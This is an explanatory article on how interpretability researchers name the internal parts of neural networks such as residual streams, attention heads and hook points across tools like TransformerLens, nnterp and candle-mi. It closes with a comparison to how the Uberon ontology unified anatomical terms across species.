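# Building a shared vocabulary for model internals across neural architectures

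## What the parts of a transformer are called

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. They examine the network's activations, which are vectors or larger arrays of numbers that exist only while the network processes a particular input, and sometimes change them to see what happens. Even a small language model produces a great many activations for every word of text, so a finding is of little use to other researchers unless they know which activation it concerns. Researchers identify an activation by its place in the architecture, the fixed plan of operations and connections that the network's designers choose before training.

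Most of the words in these addresses ("layer", "residual stream", "attention head") got their present meanings from transformers built like GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Some newer language models depart from that design by having several residual streams. Others run the same block many times, or replace attention with a recurrent state, a fixed-size memory that the model updates token by token. The same word can therefore mean different things in different models. A shared vocabulary would let researchers state whether a part of one model corresponds to a part of another.

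### One token through GPT-2

Take a prompt that opens "After John and Mary went to the store" and breaks off at "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The sensible next word is "John". The prompt comes from TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a tutorial for an open-source interpretability library, and the model there is GPT-2 Small. What follows is the path of the last token, "to". (Tokens are the words and word fragments into which a language model's input is split before anything else happens.)

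The embedding matrix $W_E$ is a lookup table that maps "to" to a vector of 768 numbers. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. Many later models encode position during attention instead.

The vector then enters the first of 12 blocks. A block is the repeated unit of the network, and in a standard transformer it consists of an attention sublayer followed by a feed-forward sublayer. Each sublayer computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to what came in:

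$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + a$$

$$x_{\text{post}} = x_{\text{mid}} + f$$

Here $x_{\text{pre}}$ is the vector entering the block, $a$ is the output of the attention sublayer, and $x_{\text{mid}}$ is their sum. The feed-forward output is $f$, and $x_{\text{post}}$ is the vector leaving the block, which becomes $x_{\text{pre}}$ for the next one. This running sum is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own.

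Each sublayer takes as input a normalized copy of the running sum, written $\hat{x}$ below. To produce this copy, layer normalization subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then rescales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. The sum itself stays unnormalized. Researchers call this arrangement pre-norm. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note that modern models consistently use it, whereas early transformers normalized each sublayer's output.

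The attention sublayer contains 12 attention heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query from the vector at "to", plus a key and a value from the vector at every position up to and including "to". All three have 64 entries. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by $\sqrt{64}$ and passed through a softmax, gives a set of positive weights that sum to one. These weights form the attention pattern, $A$. The head averages the values using those weights and maps the result back up to 768 numbers. Leaving out bias terms, the attention output at position $i$ is

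$$a_i = \sum_{h=1}^{12} \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, \hat{x}_j W_V^h W_O^h$$

where $W_V^h$ produces the values of head $h$ and $W_O^h$ maps its average back to full width. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Our "to" depends on it completely, since nothing about the word "to" settles who gets the milk.

The feed-forward sublayer, which many papers call the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), treats each position separately. It expands the normalized $x_{\text{mid}}$ to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each, and projects back down:

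$$f_i = g(\hat{x}_{\text{mid},i} W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$$

The 3,072 values that come out of $g$ are the activations of the block's neurons.

The model applies one more normalization after the twelfth block, and then the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the 768 numbers into a score, or logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In the notebook's run, the logit for "John" is 4.276 higher than the logit for "Mary", which makes "John" about 72 times as probable.

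Because every sublayer only adds, the whole journey unrolls into a single sum. Counting blocks from zero, with $x_0$ for the starting vector:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{11} \left(a^l + f^l\right)$$

Ferrando and colleagues show that, because the unembedding is linear, a researcher can split any logit into one contribution from each head and each feed-forward sublayer. The split is exact only if the researcher treats the divisor in the final normalization as a constant, since that divisor depends on the entire sum of component outputs.

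### Methods that need an address

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, that a researcher trains to read some property from the activations at one place. The logit lens needs no training: it applies the model's own final normalization and unembedding to the residual stream partway up, as if the remaining blocks did not exist. The two methods can put the same event in different places. In a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, the experiments in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) recovered the answer to simple arithmetic with a linear probe as early as layer 5, while the logit lens gave sensible output only from about layer 7. (Layer numbers in results like these count whole blocks.)

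Finding information somewhere doesn't show that the model uses it there. For that, researchers intervene. Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run and measures the effect on the output. The TransformerLens notebook pairs the milk prompt with a corrupted version in which John does the giving, so that "Mary" becomes the right answer and the logit difference between "John" and "Mary" falls to −2.738. It then runs the corrupted prompt over and over, each time restoring the original $x_{\text{pre}}$ at one position in one block, and scores the outcome:

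$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $d$ is the logit difference. Zero means the patch did nothing and one means it brought the original answer back in full. At first only the position of the name just before "gave" matters, the one place where the two prompts differ. Then heads in layers 7 and 8 move the information to the final token. The notebook has to add that the layers are 7 and 8, "not 8 and 9", because the patches went in at the start of each block. A reader who took them for patches to $x_{\text{post}}$ would blame the wrong heads.

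Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation to shift the model's behavior in some direction. One common method takes the difference between the activations of two contrasting prompts and adds a multiple of it. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) combined steering, patching and the logit lens in one viewer that shows the residual stream as a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. They used it to examine Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer open model from Google, on questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Texas" was readable both at the Dallas token and at the end of the prompt. Swapping the state or country at the city token could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time, but the model did not use the copy at the end. The token therefore matters as much as the layer, and a result can't be reproduced unless it includes both.

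Sparse autoencoders are small extra networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction represents one recognizable concept. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the residual stream, the attention output, the feed-forward output and the neuron activations as places where an autoencoder can be applied. Each location needs its own autoencoder, trained on activations from that location.

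### Where the names came from

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published in December 2021 by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced the current description of the residual stream. Researchers had often called the same vectors "embeddings". Elhage and colleagues preferred "residual stream" partly because it emphasizes that sublayers add their outputs to the vector, and partly because "embedding" obscures the fact that the vector at a token's position often holds information about other tokens. They described the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, with sublayers that "read" from it and "write" to it through linear maps.

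They also redescribed attention heads. The original transformer paper joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one large matrix. Splitting that matrix into one piece per head gives the same output, written as a sum of each head's contribution. Each head can then be treated as a separate part of the model and studied or deleted by itself.

The models behind this picture were small. Elhage and colleagues worked mainly with transformers that had at most two layers and no feed-forward sublayers, and they set normalization and biases aside. They also remarked that the stream's full linearity, which the term has relied on from the start, is very unusual among neural networks.

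On the same day, Anthropic published *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a description of its internal tool for this work. *Garcon* gave names such as `layers.4.mlp.post_activation` to "probe points" (unrelated to the classifiers above), the places where a researcher could read or change an activation. The set of probe points could vary with a model's architecture.

Neel Nanda, a co-author of both pieces, later left Anthropic, found the open-source tooling frustrating, and wrote TransformerLens, whose repository dates from August 2022 according to the software index ecosyste.ms. Its hook points follow Garcon's design. A hook point is a named place in a network's computation where a tool can read or change an activation, and the library's original names line up closely with the two equations:

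| Quantity | Meaning | Size in GPT-2 Small, per token | Short name in TransformerLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_{\text{pre}}$ | residual stream entering the block | 768 | `resid_pre` |
| $a$ | attention output, summed over heads | 768 | `attn_out` |
| $x_{\text{mid}}$ | residual stream between the sublayers | 768 | `resid_mid` |
| $f$ | feed-forward output | 768 | `mlp_out` |
| $x_{\text{post}}$ | residual stream leaving the block | 768 | `resid_post` |

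A full name adds the block number, as in `blocks.5.hook_resid_post`.

Nanda was open about having GPT-2 in mind. The library's description still presents TransformerLens as a tool for "GPT-2 Style language models", and the transformer section of Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* is "mostly a description of how GPT-2 works", because Nanda considered the many variants essentially the same. That was mostly true, but in GPT-J, Pythia, Phi and several other models, both sublayers take $x_{\text{pre}}$ as input and the block adds $a$ and $f$ together at the end. These models have no $x_{\text{mid}}$, so the developers leave that hook point out in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module*.

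Even the standard block has no fully settled terminology. Elhage and colleagues use "block" for a unit made of two "layers", while Zhang and colleagues use "layer" for a unit made of two "blocks". Ferrando and colleagues count layers from one and Zhang and colleagues in effect from zero, so the symbol for the mid-block state of layer 10 refers to the tenth block in the first survey and the eleventh in the second. In a comment in *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, the TransformerLens developers call keeping track of indexes the "biggest footgun and source of bugs" in that code. For example, the text of their own tutorial says that head 7 will be switched off, but the code switches off head 8.

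### The same request in a model with four streams

Slips like these are a nuisance, but a careful reader can correct them because there is a single right answer. For example, if both sides count layers from zero, "the residual stream after layer 10" in GPT-2 Small means `blocks.10.hook_resid_post`, which contains 768 numbers for each token.

The same request is ambiguous for Motif 3, a recent language model, in a way that better bookkeeping can't resolve. Its technical report, *Motif 3* (2026), describes four parallel residual streams that are mixed using weights that vary from token to token. "The residual stream after layer 10" could mean all four vectors, any one of them, or the weighted blend that the next sublayer takes as input.

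The choice affects results. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams and patched the streams one at a time. Streams 0 and 2 were more sensitive than streams 1 and 3. Two teams could each patch "the residual stream" at the same depth of that model and correctly report quite different effects. Peng and colleagues add that most interpretability techniques implicitly assume a single stream and so don't transfer directly to such models.

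A common vocabulary lets a researcher repeat an experiment on a second model without first studying its code. The MicroLens viewer, for example, locates a model's blocks automatically and runs on GPT-2, Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and most similar models. The TransformerLens developers say that under their original design, "interpretability code written once worked everywhere", which they call "beautiful in theory". In practice, somebody had to rewrite each new architecture by hand to fit the common structure, and every departure from the original code was a possible bug.

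A method that works on one model can also fail on another whose parts have the same names. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, which have a residual stream and an unembedding, as GPT-2 does. A researcher moving a method to a new model therefore needs to know which part corresponds to the old one, how close the correspondence is, and whether anyone has checked that the method still works there. Sometimes no counterpart exists. For example, a request for $x_{\text{mid}}$ in Pythia should return an error rather than a different vector of the same length.

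## How current tools name model internals

Most researchers load open language models with Transformers, a Python library from Hugging Face. The library has separate code for each architecture, which defines a model as a tree of named parts called modules. Programmers chose the names one architecture at a time. The list of blocks, for example, is `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in LLaMA, Meta's family of open models, so a script that reads block 5 of GPT-2 crashes on LLaMA. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, attributes the inconsistent names to a library design that puts flexibility ahead of consistency, but adds that some of the variety reflects real differences between architectures.

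The table gives the names of five parts in GPT-2, LLaMA and Qwen3, a 2025 model family from Alibaba. The last two columns give the canonical names in two interpretability tools, meaning the single name each tool uses for corresponding parts of different models. For parts inside a block, the table leaves out the path to the block.

| Part | GPT-2 | LLaMA | Qwen3 | nnterp | TransformerLens 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
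| token embedding | `transformer.wte` | `model.embed_tokens` | `model.embed_tokens` | `embed_tokens` | `embed` |
| list of blocks | `transformer.h` | `model.layers` | `model.layers` | `layers` | `blocks` |
| attention sublayer | `attn` | `self_attn` | `self_attn` | `self_attn` | `attn` |
| key weights | part of `attn.c_attn` | `self_attn.k_proj` | `self_attn.k_proj` | none | `attn.k` |
| final normalization | `transformer.ln_f` | `model.norm` | `model.norm` | `ln_final` | `ln_final` |

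The GPT-2 and LLaMA names come from TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification*, which describes Qwen3 as nearly identical to LLaMA. Most modern models use LLaMA's layout but not always its names. For instance, Apertus resembles Qwen3 but has different names for its normalization layers, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*.

In the row for key weights, GPT-2 has no module that corresponds to LLaMA's `k_proj` because it computes queries, keys and values with one large matrix, `c_attn`. The keys are the middle third of that matrix's output. Modules with the same name can also differ in structure. All three models call the feed-forward sublayer `mlp`, but GPT-2's has two weight matrices and LLaMA's has three. LLaMA's extra matrix computes a gate, a vector that multiplies the expanded activations entry by entry.

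Others wanted a common list of names before interpretability researchers did. OpenDelta's *Common Structure Mapping*, part of the documentation for a fine-tuning library, pairs the original names with a unified set that includes `attn`, `q`, `k`, `v` and `proj`. Current interpretability tools get their canonical names by rewriting the model, renaming its modules or wrapping them.

### Rewriting the model

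Until version 3, TransformerLens loaded a model's weights into its own reimplementation of the model, which made the names uniform but could make the activations differ from those of the original implementation.

Some of the differences were deliberate. By default, the old loader altered the weights in ways that preserve the model's predictions but change its activations. One alteration relies on the fact that layer normalization starts by subtracting the mean. For any number $c$, with $\mathbf{1}$ the vector of ones,

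$$\text{LN}(x + c\mathbf{1}) = \text{LN}(x)$$

Shifting every entry of the residual stream by the same amount therefore has no effect on later computation. The loader used this freedom to center the weights, so that each sublayer's output has a mean of zero. The residual stream then contains different numbers, although every sublayer receives the same normalized input as before. (LLaMA's normalization, RMSNorm, divides by the vector's root mean square without subtracting the mean, so the argument fails there.)

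A second alteration moves the learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ of the normalization into the linear map that follows. If $z$ is the vector after the subtraction and division, and the next map has weights $W$ and bias $b$, then

$$(\gamma \odot z + \beta)W + b = z\,(\text{diag}(\gamma)W) + (\beta W + b)$$

The loader stores the two bracketed terms on the right as the new weights and bias. The result is the same, but a researcher who reads the output of the normalization now gets $z$ instead of $\gamma \odot z + \beta$. The loader also moves the bias on the values into the attention output, which works because attention weights sum to one, so a constant added to every value passes through the average unchanged. It also subtracts the mean from the unembedding matrix, which shifts all the logits for a token by the same amount and doesn't change the probabilities.

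These details matter to anyone who reuses a result. If a linear probe with weights $w$ is trained on a centered residual stream and then run on the uncentered one, its score is off by $c\sum_k w_k$, where $c$ can differ from token to token. TransformerLens 3 loads the raw weights. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old hook names and, by default, the old processing, but an option restores only the names. Two researchers using the same model and library version can therefore read `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` and get different vectors. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends the processed weights for the logit lens and the raw ones for matching Hugging Face's logits.

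candle-mi, a library for the programming language Rust, also rewrites models with hook points built in. It follows TransformerLens' naming convention. candle-mi's *Hook Point Reference and Intervention Walkthrough* lists 14 hook points for transformers and a separate set for the recurrent model RWKV, with the size of each activation. It is also precise about timing. Many models encode position by rotating the queries and keys, and `hook_q` and `hook_k` refer to the vectors before that rotation. If a researcher replaces a query there, the model still rotates the replacement.

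Even so, copied names did not always keep their meanings. In version 0.1.3 of candle-mi, `blocks.5.mlp.hook_pre` is the normalized input to the feed-forward sublayer, which has as many entries as the residual stream. In TransformerLens, the same string refers to the expanded vector just before the nonlinearity, as the size given in its *TransformerBridge Model Structure* shows. Confusing these two vectors would probably cause an error because their lengths differ, but confusing two vectors of equal length would not.

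candle-mi has an escape hatch for names outside its list: any string it doesn't recognize becomes a `Custom` hook point. A developer can then expose a part peculiar to one model without waiting for the library to adopt a name for it. The drawback is that a misspelled name also becomes a valid custom one. When the researcher asks for the activation by name, the `require` function returns an error, but an intervention has no such second step. Unless the code for that model checks the name, a misspelled intervention would simply never run, and the researcher would record an effect of zero. Rust users can avoid this by writing `HookPoint::ResidPost(5)`, which the compiler checks, instead of the string.

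### Renaming the original modules

nnterp leaves Hugging Face's code in place and changes only the labels. It builds on nnsight, a library for reading and editing any value inside a running PyTorch model, which can give modules new names. nnterp has a set of renaming rules for each supported architecture, and every model ends up with the same tree:

```
embed_tokens
layers[i]
    self_attn
    mlp
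ln_final
lm_head
```

For GPT-2, the renaming rules in Dumas's package change `transformer` to `model` and `h` to `layers`, then shorten the resulting `model.layers` to `layers`. They also change `attn` to `self_attn` and `transformer.ln_f` to `ln_final`. LLaMA needs fewer changes because, according to the package's README, Dumas based the target names on LLaMA's. *A unified interface for mechanistic interpretability of transformers* notes that OPT uses yet another naming scheme. The original names still work after renaming. For a model with no built-in rules, a researcher can supply a short list of its module names.

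On top of the tree, nnterp offers shortcuts such as `layers_output[5]`, which a researcher can both read and overwrite. Since the model still runs Hugging Face's own code, its numbers are exactly the original ones. What could go wrong is the labeling, so nnterp runs four checks whenever it loads a model:

1. The modules' outputs have the expected shapes.
2. Attention weights sum to one (only if the researcher has switched on access to them).
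3. Interventions change the model's output.
4. Causality holds when nnterp skips layers.

Dumas calls these sanity checks and warns that they may miss subtle mistakes in identifying modules. Google's Gemma 2, for example, normalizes the feed-forward output once more before adding it to the residual stream. nnterp's `mlps_output` gives the output of the module called `mlp`, which is the vector before that extra normalization. Adding this vector to $x_{\text{mid}}$ doesn't produce $x_{\text{post}}$, so it isn't the $f$ of the standard equations. All four checks would still pass, because the vector has the right length and changing it changes the model's output. candle-mi names the vectors before and after the extra normalization separately, using `mlp.hook_post` and `hook_mlp_out`. The two vectors are identical in every other transformer it supports.

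The larger limitation is that renaming works only for the parts of a model that Hugging Face's programmers made into modules. Attention weights are an intermediate variable, so nnterp has to find them inside each architecture's code, and a new release that renames the variable can stop nnterp from finding them. Getting them also requires running a slower version of attention. The paper leaves queries, keys, values and the feed-forward sublayer's intermediate activations to future work.

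*MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework, built on nnterp, for assembling interpretability experiments from reusable steps. Its addresses can specify the head and the token position. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` means the query of head 3 in layer 5, at the last token. Including the token position improves on a bare hook name. But only the path-patching operation accepts the query part, and Murano standardizes just three aliases (`residual`, `attn_out` and `mlp_out`). It stores any other module path as the researcher typed it, so two addresses for corresponding parts can still differ.

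### Wrapping modules in adapters

TransformerLens stopped rewriting models in April 2026. Larson (2026), the library's new maintainer, writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that support for new models had lagged behind the field and requests for specific models kept accumulating. Version 3 runs Hugging Face's code and wraps each module. Someone still has to write an adapter for each architecture, but this takes much less code than rewriting a model.

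An adapter first records configuration details, such as whether the model uses layer normalization or RMSNorm, how it encodes position, and whether its feed-forward sublayers have a gate.

Next, the component mapping pairs each canonical name with a path in Hugging Face's code and a type of wrapper. For LLaMA's keys, it pairs `k` with `k_proj`. GPT-2 has no such module, so a special wrapper splits the output of `c_attn` into queries, keys and values. The researcher can then read the keys as if GPT-2 had computed them separately.

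The last part converts weights. LLaMA stores the query weights of all its heads in one two-dimensional array. The adapter's rule for it is

```
(n h) m -> n m h
```

where `n` is the number of heads, `h` the length of a query and `m` the width of the residual stream. The rule cuts the array into `n` pieces, so that each head gets its own matrix from the residual stream to a query. The rule for keys is the same except that `n` is the number of key heads, which in many models is smaller.

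Wrappers differ in how much of the original model they keep. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package* describes one that recomputes attention to expose the scores and the attention pattern. It is for models that fuse their query, key and value weights and use ALiBi, a method that encodes position by adding a distance-based bias to the attention scores. Recomputing attention again means rewriting part of the model, which risks introducing errors. The project guards against errors with tests that compare each adapter's outputs with those of the original model. It may soon rely on these tests more, since Larson is working on a tool that has Claude draft adapters.

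Version 3 also changed the canonical names. Every component now has a `hook_in` and a `hook_out`, so `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` has become `blocks.5.hook_out`. This scheme is easy to apply to any module, but the name no longer identifies the vector as the residual stream, only as the output of block 5. Old names still work as aliases, and the documentation lists one new name, `attn.hook_out`, with two different old ones. Larson lists the aliases as candidates for removal in version 4.

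Some old names return a different activation in certain models, or are missing. In compatibility mode, `hook_attn_in` normally returns the residual stream before the attention sublayer normalizes it. In OLMo 2 and in models like BERT, which normalize elsewhere in the block, it returns the residual stream after attention. DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 models compress their keys and values together, and for these models the developers leave out the separate names for the query, key and value inputs. Leaving a name out is safer than letting it return a different activation, and the same is true of $x_{\text{mid}}$ in Pythia.

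### Coverage and gaps

Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring the internals of language models, released interp-engine on August 31, 2026. Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, describes it as an extension of vLLM, software for running language models at high speed. The engine offers 34 standardized hook points on models from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. These include `resid_post`, `attn` and a new kind of point for models with several residual streams. A diagram of each major architecture shows where a point is and how the model derives its value, with a code snippet to load it. Users can also compare two architectures, such as Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, side by side.

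The multi-stream points address the ambiguity in models like Motif 3, because researchers have to choose between separate points. Not all of the 34 points can exist in every model, since some, like GPT-2, have only one stream. The standard is a common list, and each architecture uses the points that apply to it.

| Tool | Approach | Stated coverage | What it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 2 | rewrites the model | about two dozen model families | parts down to single heads and neurons |
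| candle-mi | rewrites the model | LLaMA 3, Qwen2, Gemma, Mistral, RWKV and others | similar parts, plus RWKV's recurrent state |
| nnterp | renames modules | over 50 model variants | blocks, sublayers and, in most models, attention weights |
| TransformerLens 3 | wraps modules | 48 architectures and 9,000 models at release | parts down to queries, keys and values |
| interp-engine | extends vLLM | over 50 models validated | 34 points, some for several residual streams |

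The coverage figures measure different things. One architecture in TransformerLens can cover hundreds of models that share the same code. Dumas says in one place that nnterp supports 16 families and in another that it supports 21, and lists 26 model classes at the end. A "supported" model may also have only preliminary support, since Larson calls the first adapters for recurrent and hybrid models rough proofs of concept.

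Validation is more informative to a researcher than the size of the list. Lin's team compared interp-engine's outputs on more than 50 models with those of Hugging Face's code and other interpretability tools. They found several wrong outputs from the other tools, which suggests that such errors are fairly common and that users don't notice them. However, matching outputs don't show that a name fits. For example, two engines can return the same vector for `mlp_out` in Gemma 2 because both take it from before the extra normalization.

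There is a tradeoff between speed and detail. *vLLM-Lens*, another extension of vLLM, works only with the residual stream, but it tested three lie-detection probes on 371 samples in under four and a half minutes on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model. interp-engine is an attempt to provide both speed and detail, and Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

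### When the code under a name changes

Tools that run Hugging Face's code reproduce its behavior exactly, but they also get every change that Hugging Face makes to it. In July 2025, version 4.54 of the library changed a block's return value in Llama and Qwen models from a tuple (a fixed list in Python) to an array. The array, previously the first item in the tuple, holds the block's output for every prompt in the batch.

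Interpretability code often used `output[0]` to take the first item of the output. When the output was a tuple, this returned the whole array. Now that the output is the array itself, the same code returns only the output for the first prompt, and Python raises no error because both uses are legal.

Suppose a researcher steers 32 prompts at once with the line `output[0][:] += v`. Before the update, the line adds the vector `v` at every token of all 32 prompts. After the update, it steers only the first prompt. If steering raises a word's logit by 3.2 on each steered prompt, the measured average falls from 3.2 to 0.1, and the researcher would probably conclude that the vector barely works. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

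Reading the release notes, Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, would not have helped much. They list six breaking changes, none of which concerns the output of blocks. They also describe a cleanup of the code that handles requests for hidden states and attention weights. The cleanup kept the functionality and broke nothing for people who only run the models, but it is the likely source of the change in block output.

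nnterp's checks caught the change on the first day. The shape check is the obvious one to fail, since it tests what each module returns when the model loads. nnterp's `layers_output[5]` also returns the array whether the block wraps it in a tuple or not, so code written with the shortcut doesn't need to know. The older TransformerLens had a different kind of protection: its hook points sat in its own code, where a change to Hugging Face's blocks could not reach them.

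The inconsistency persists in nnsight 0.8.4, from November 2026, where a GPT-2 block returns a plain array but the attention sublayer inside it returns a tuple, so `output[0]` is right for the sublayer and wrong for the block. Hugging Face has also kept rebuilding its Transformers library. *Transformers v5*, from January 2026, was the first major release in five years and contained 1,200 commits, or recorded code changes, since the previous minor version. A researcher who reports a result at `model.layers[5]` should therefore also give the library version.

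## Choosing what a definition rests on

Tool developers currently decide case by case which parts of two models get the same canonical name. A definition that other people can apply must state what it rests on. The four obvious candidates are the module's name in the code, the form of its computation, its causal role (what changes later in the network when a researcher alters it), and the function it learned in training.

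Attention heads and induction heads make a good test because designers create attention heads, while induction heads arise through training. An induction head is an attention head that has learned to continue repeated text. At the last token of the prompt "Mary Smith met John, and then Mary", an induction head attends to "Smith", the token after the first "Mary", and raises its logit. Elhage and colleagues described such heads in their two-layer transformers.

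The table shows what a researcher would find on each basis in GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads.

| Basis | Looking for attention heads | Looking for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| module name | none | none |
| form of computation | all 144 | all 144, with no way to tell which are induction heads |
| causal role | only heads whose removal changes the output | induction heads, plus other parts with the same effect |
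| learned function | only heads whose function somebody has worked out | induction heads, once training has produced them |

### Testing the four bases

GPT-2's code has one module for each attention sublayer, and the 12 heads inside it are slices of shared matrices, so a search by module name finds no attention heads. It can't find induction heads either, because they form during training and aren't defined in the code. Different parts can also have the same name, as with the `mlp` modules of GPT-2 and LLaMA. Researchers still need module names to locate parts, but the names don't explain why two parts correspond.

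A definition based on form works well for attention heads. Anyone can check by reading the code that a component computes queries, keys and values and takes a weighted average of the values. But this check can't identify induction heads, because an untrained copy of GPT-2 passes it and has none.

Form has a subtler problem, which is that one function can have two forms. Khatri, Laakkonen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Anatomy of Attention*, write the output of an attention head at position $i$ with an unspecified similarity function:

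$$z_i = \sum_j \frac{\text{sim}(q_i, k_j)}{\sum_{j'} \text{sim}(q_i, k_{j'})}\, v_j$$

Standard attention uses the exponential of the scaled dot product. Linear attention, a cheaper variant, uses $\text{sim}(q,k) = \phi(q) \cdot \phi(k)$ for some function $\phi$ that transforms each vector separately. The query then comes out of both sums:

$$z_i = \frac{\phi(q_i)\left(\sum_j \phi(k_j)^\top v_j\right)}{\phi(q_i)\left(\sum_j \phi(k_j)^\top\right)}$$

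Both expressions for linear attention give the same output for every input. A program that follows the first computes a weight for every pair of tokens, or a million weights for a 1,000-token prompt. A program that follows the second never computes those weights, and stores only the bracketed sums, whose size doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. A definition that requires an attention pattern includes the first program and excludes the second. Whoever writes the definition has to decide whether it concerns the function a program computes or the steps it takes to compute it.

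To establish a causal role, a researcher changes a part and measures the effect. The effect depends on the inputs. Removing an induction head should hurt a model on repeated text but may do nothing elsewhere. A neuron that had memorized "Smith" as the word after "Mary" would have the same effect on the prompt above, although it works differently. If another head takes over when the induction head is removed, the researcher finds no role.

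Matching causal roles between models requires limits on which alignments are allowed. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Sutter and colleagues that a researcher can align any high-level explanation with any way of dividing up a network if networks are not assumed to represent information linearly. A successful match is then uninformative, because any explanation would match.

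A definition based on learned function identifies induction heads directly but doesn't cover most other heads. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, point out that a transformer's internal components, such as attention heads, typically have no prior interpretation. Searching for heads by function is also still imprecise. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a system that retrieves components by what they do. When the task was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, the system's top 30 heads in GPT-2 included five of the seven known "name-mover" heads, which copy the name to the end of the prompt. That is well above chance, but 30 is about a fifth of the heads in GPT-2 Small, so the search produces a useful shortlist but defines name-mover heads poorly.

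### How Uberon joined the anatomies of different species

Biologists had a similar problem describing animals. The databases for humans, mice, zebrafish and fruit flies each used its own ontology, a set of defined terms and logical relations that a computer can reason over. A statement in one ontology could be false for another species. For example, the human ontology placed every mammary gland in the chest, which is wrong for mice.

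*Uberon, an integrative multi-species anatomy ontology* (Mungall, Torniai and colleagues, 2012) added a layer of species-neutral terms above the existing ontologies. Each term is a class, a set of things that share stated properties. Uberon's "lung" covers the lungs of birds and mammals, and a logical statement makes the mouse ontology's "lung" equivalent to an Uberon lung that is part of a mouse. A search for genes active in the lung can then collect results from several databases, including those recorded under parts of the lung. The first published version had over 6,500 classes and more than 17,000 links to other ontologies.

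Mungall's team generally added a class only where they needed to generalize over existing ones. They handled differences between species in two ways. One was to make the general class neutral and put narrower classes under it. For example, "mammary gland" specifies no location, while "thoracic mammary gland" and "abdominal mammary gland" do. The other was to use a conditional statement. The front part of the pituitary gland develops from a structure called Rathke's pouch in land vertebrates but not in most bony fish, so Uberon states the rule for land vertebrates only. A separate class for every developmental difference would have made the ontology awkward to use.

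Uberon also had 216 taxon constraints, which state that a class occurs only in a certain group of species or never in it. These catch errors that come from matching names. Both insects and vertebrates have a "tibia", but the insect's is a leg segment and the vertebrate's is a bone. If an editor puts the fruit fly's tibia under the vertebrate one, the software combines three statements:

1. The vertebrate tibia is a bone.
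2. Bones occur only in vertebrates.
3. This tibia occurs in a fruit fly.

They contradict each other, so the software reports an error. The check uses only what the editors have already written down about legs.

### Why Uberon leaves shared ancestry out of its definitions

Biologists call two structures homologous if they descend from the same structure in a common ancestor. Uberon covers the anatomy of many species, and its editors define classes by structure, function or development rather than by homology. "Eye", for instance, means an organ that detects visible light. The class includes the eyes of flies and mice, which evolved separately, under the narrower classes "compound eye" and "camera-type eye".

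Lungs and the swim bladders of fish are the opposite case. Biologists think they are homologous, but the organs differ, so Uberon has separate classes for them. One of the four other multi-species ontologies that the editors merged into Uberon had a single class called "lung - swim bladder". Haendel, Balhoff and colleagues (2014) report in *Unification of multi-species vertebrate anatomy ontologies for comparative biology in Uberon* that they kept the two organs separate and moved the homology claims to an external file, where the evidence for each claim can also be recorded.

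Mungall and colleagues give two main reasons for this separation. Claims about ancestry are often disputed or revised, and definitions shouldn't have to change with them. It is also useful to search for similar structures that don't share ancestry. The gene *Pax6*, for example, is active in eye development in both fruit flies and humans.

The separation is less clean in practice. *A Logical Model of Homology for Comparative Biology* (Mabee, Balhoff and colleagues, 2019) observes that many names rest on an assumption of homology. Curators use "humerus" for the upper forelimb bone of all vertebrates because they assume it is the same inherited bone.

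Mabee and colleagues also tested two ways to state homology in logic. In the first, every pectoral fin is homologous to *some* forelimb, and every forelimb to *some* pectoral fin. The second introduces an ancestral structure from which all pectoral fins and forelimbs descend, which makes every fin homologous to *every* forelimb. The first version returned what a biologist would expect on five of seven test queries about fins and limbs. The second returned all the expected results, along with the search term and its subclasses, but it needs a kind of reasoning that is much slower on large ontologies.

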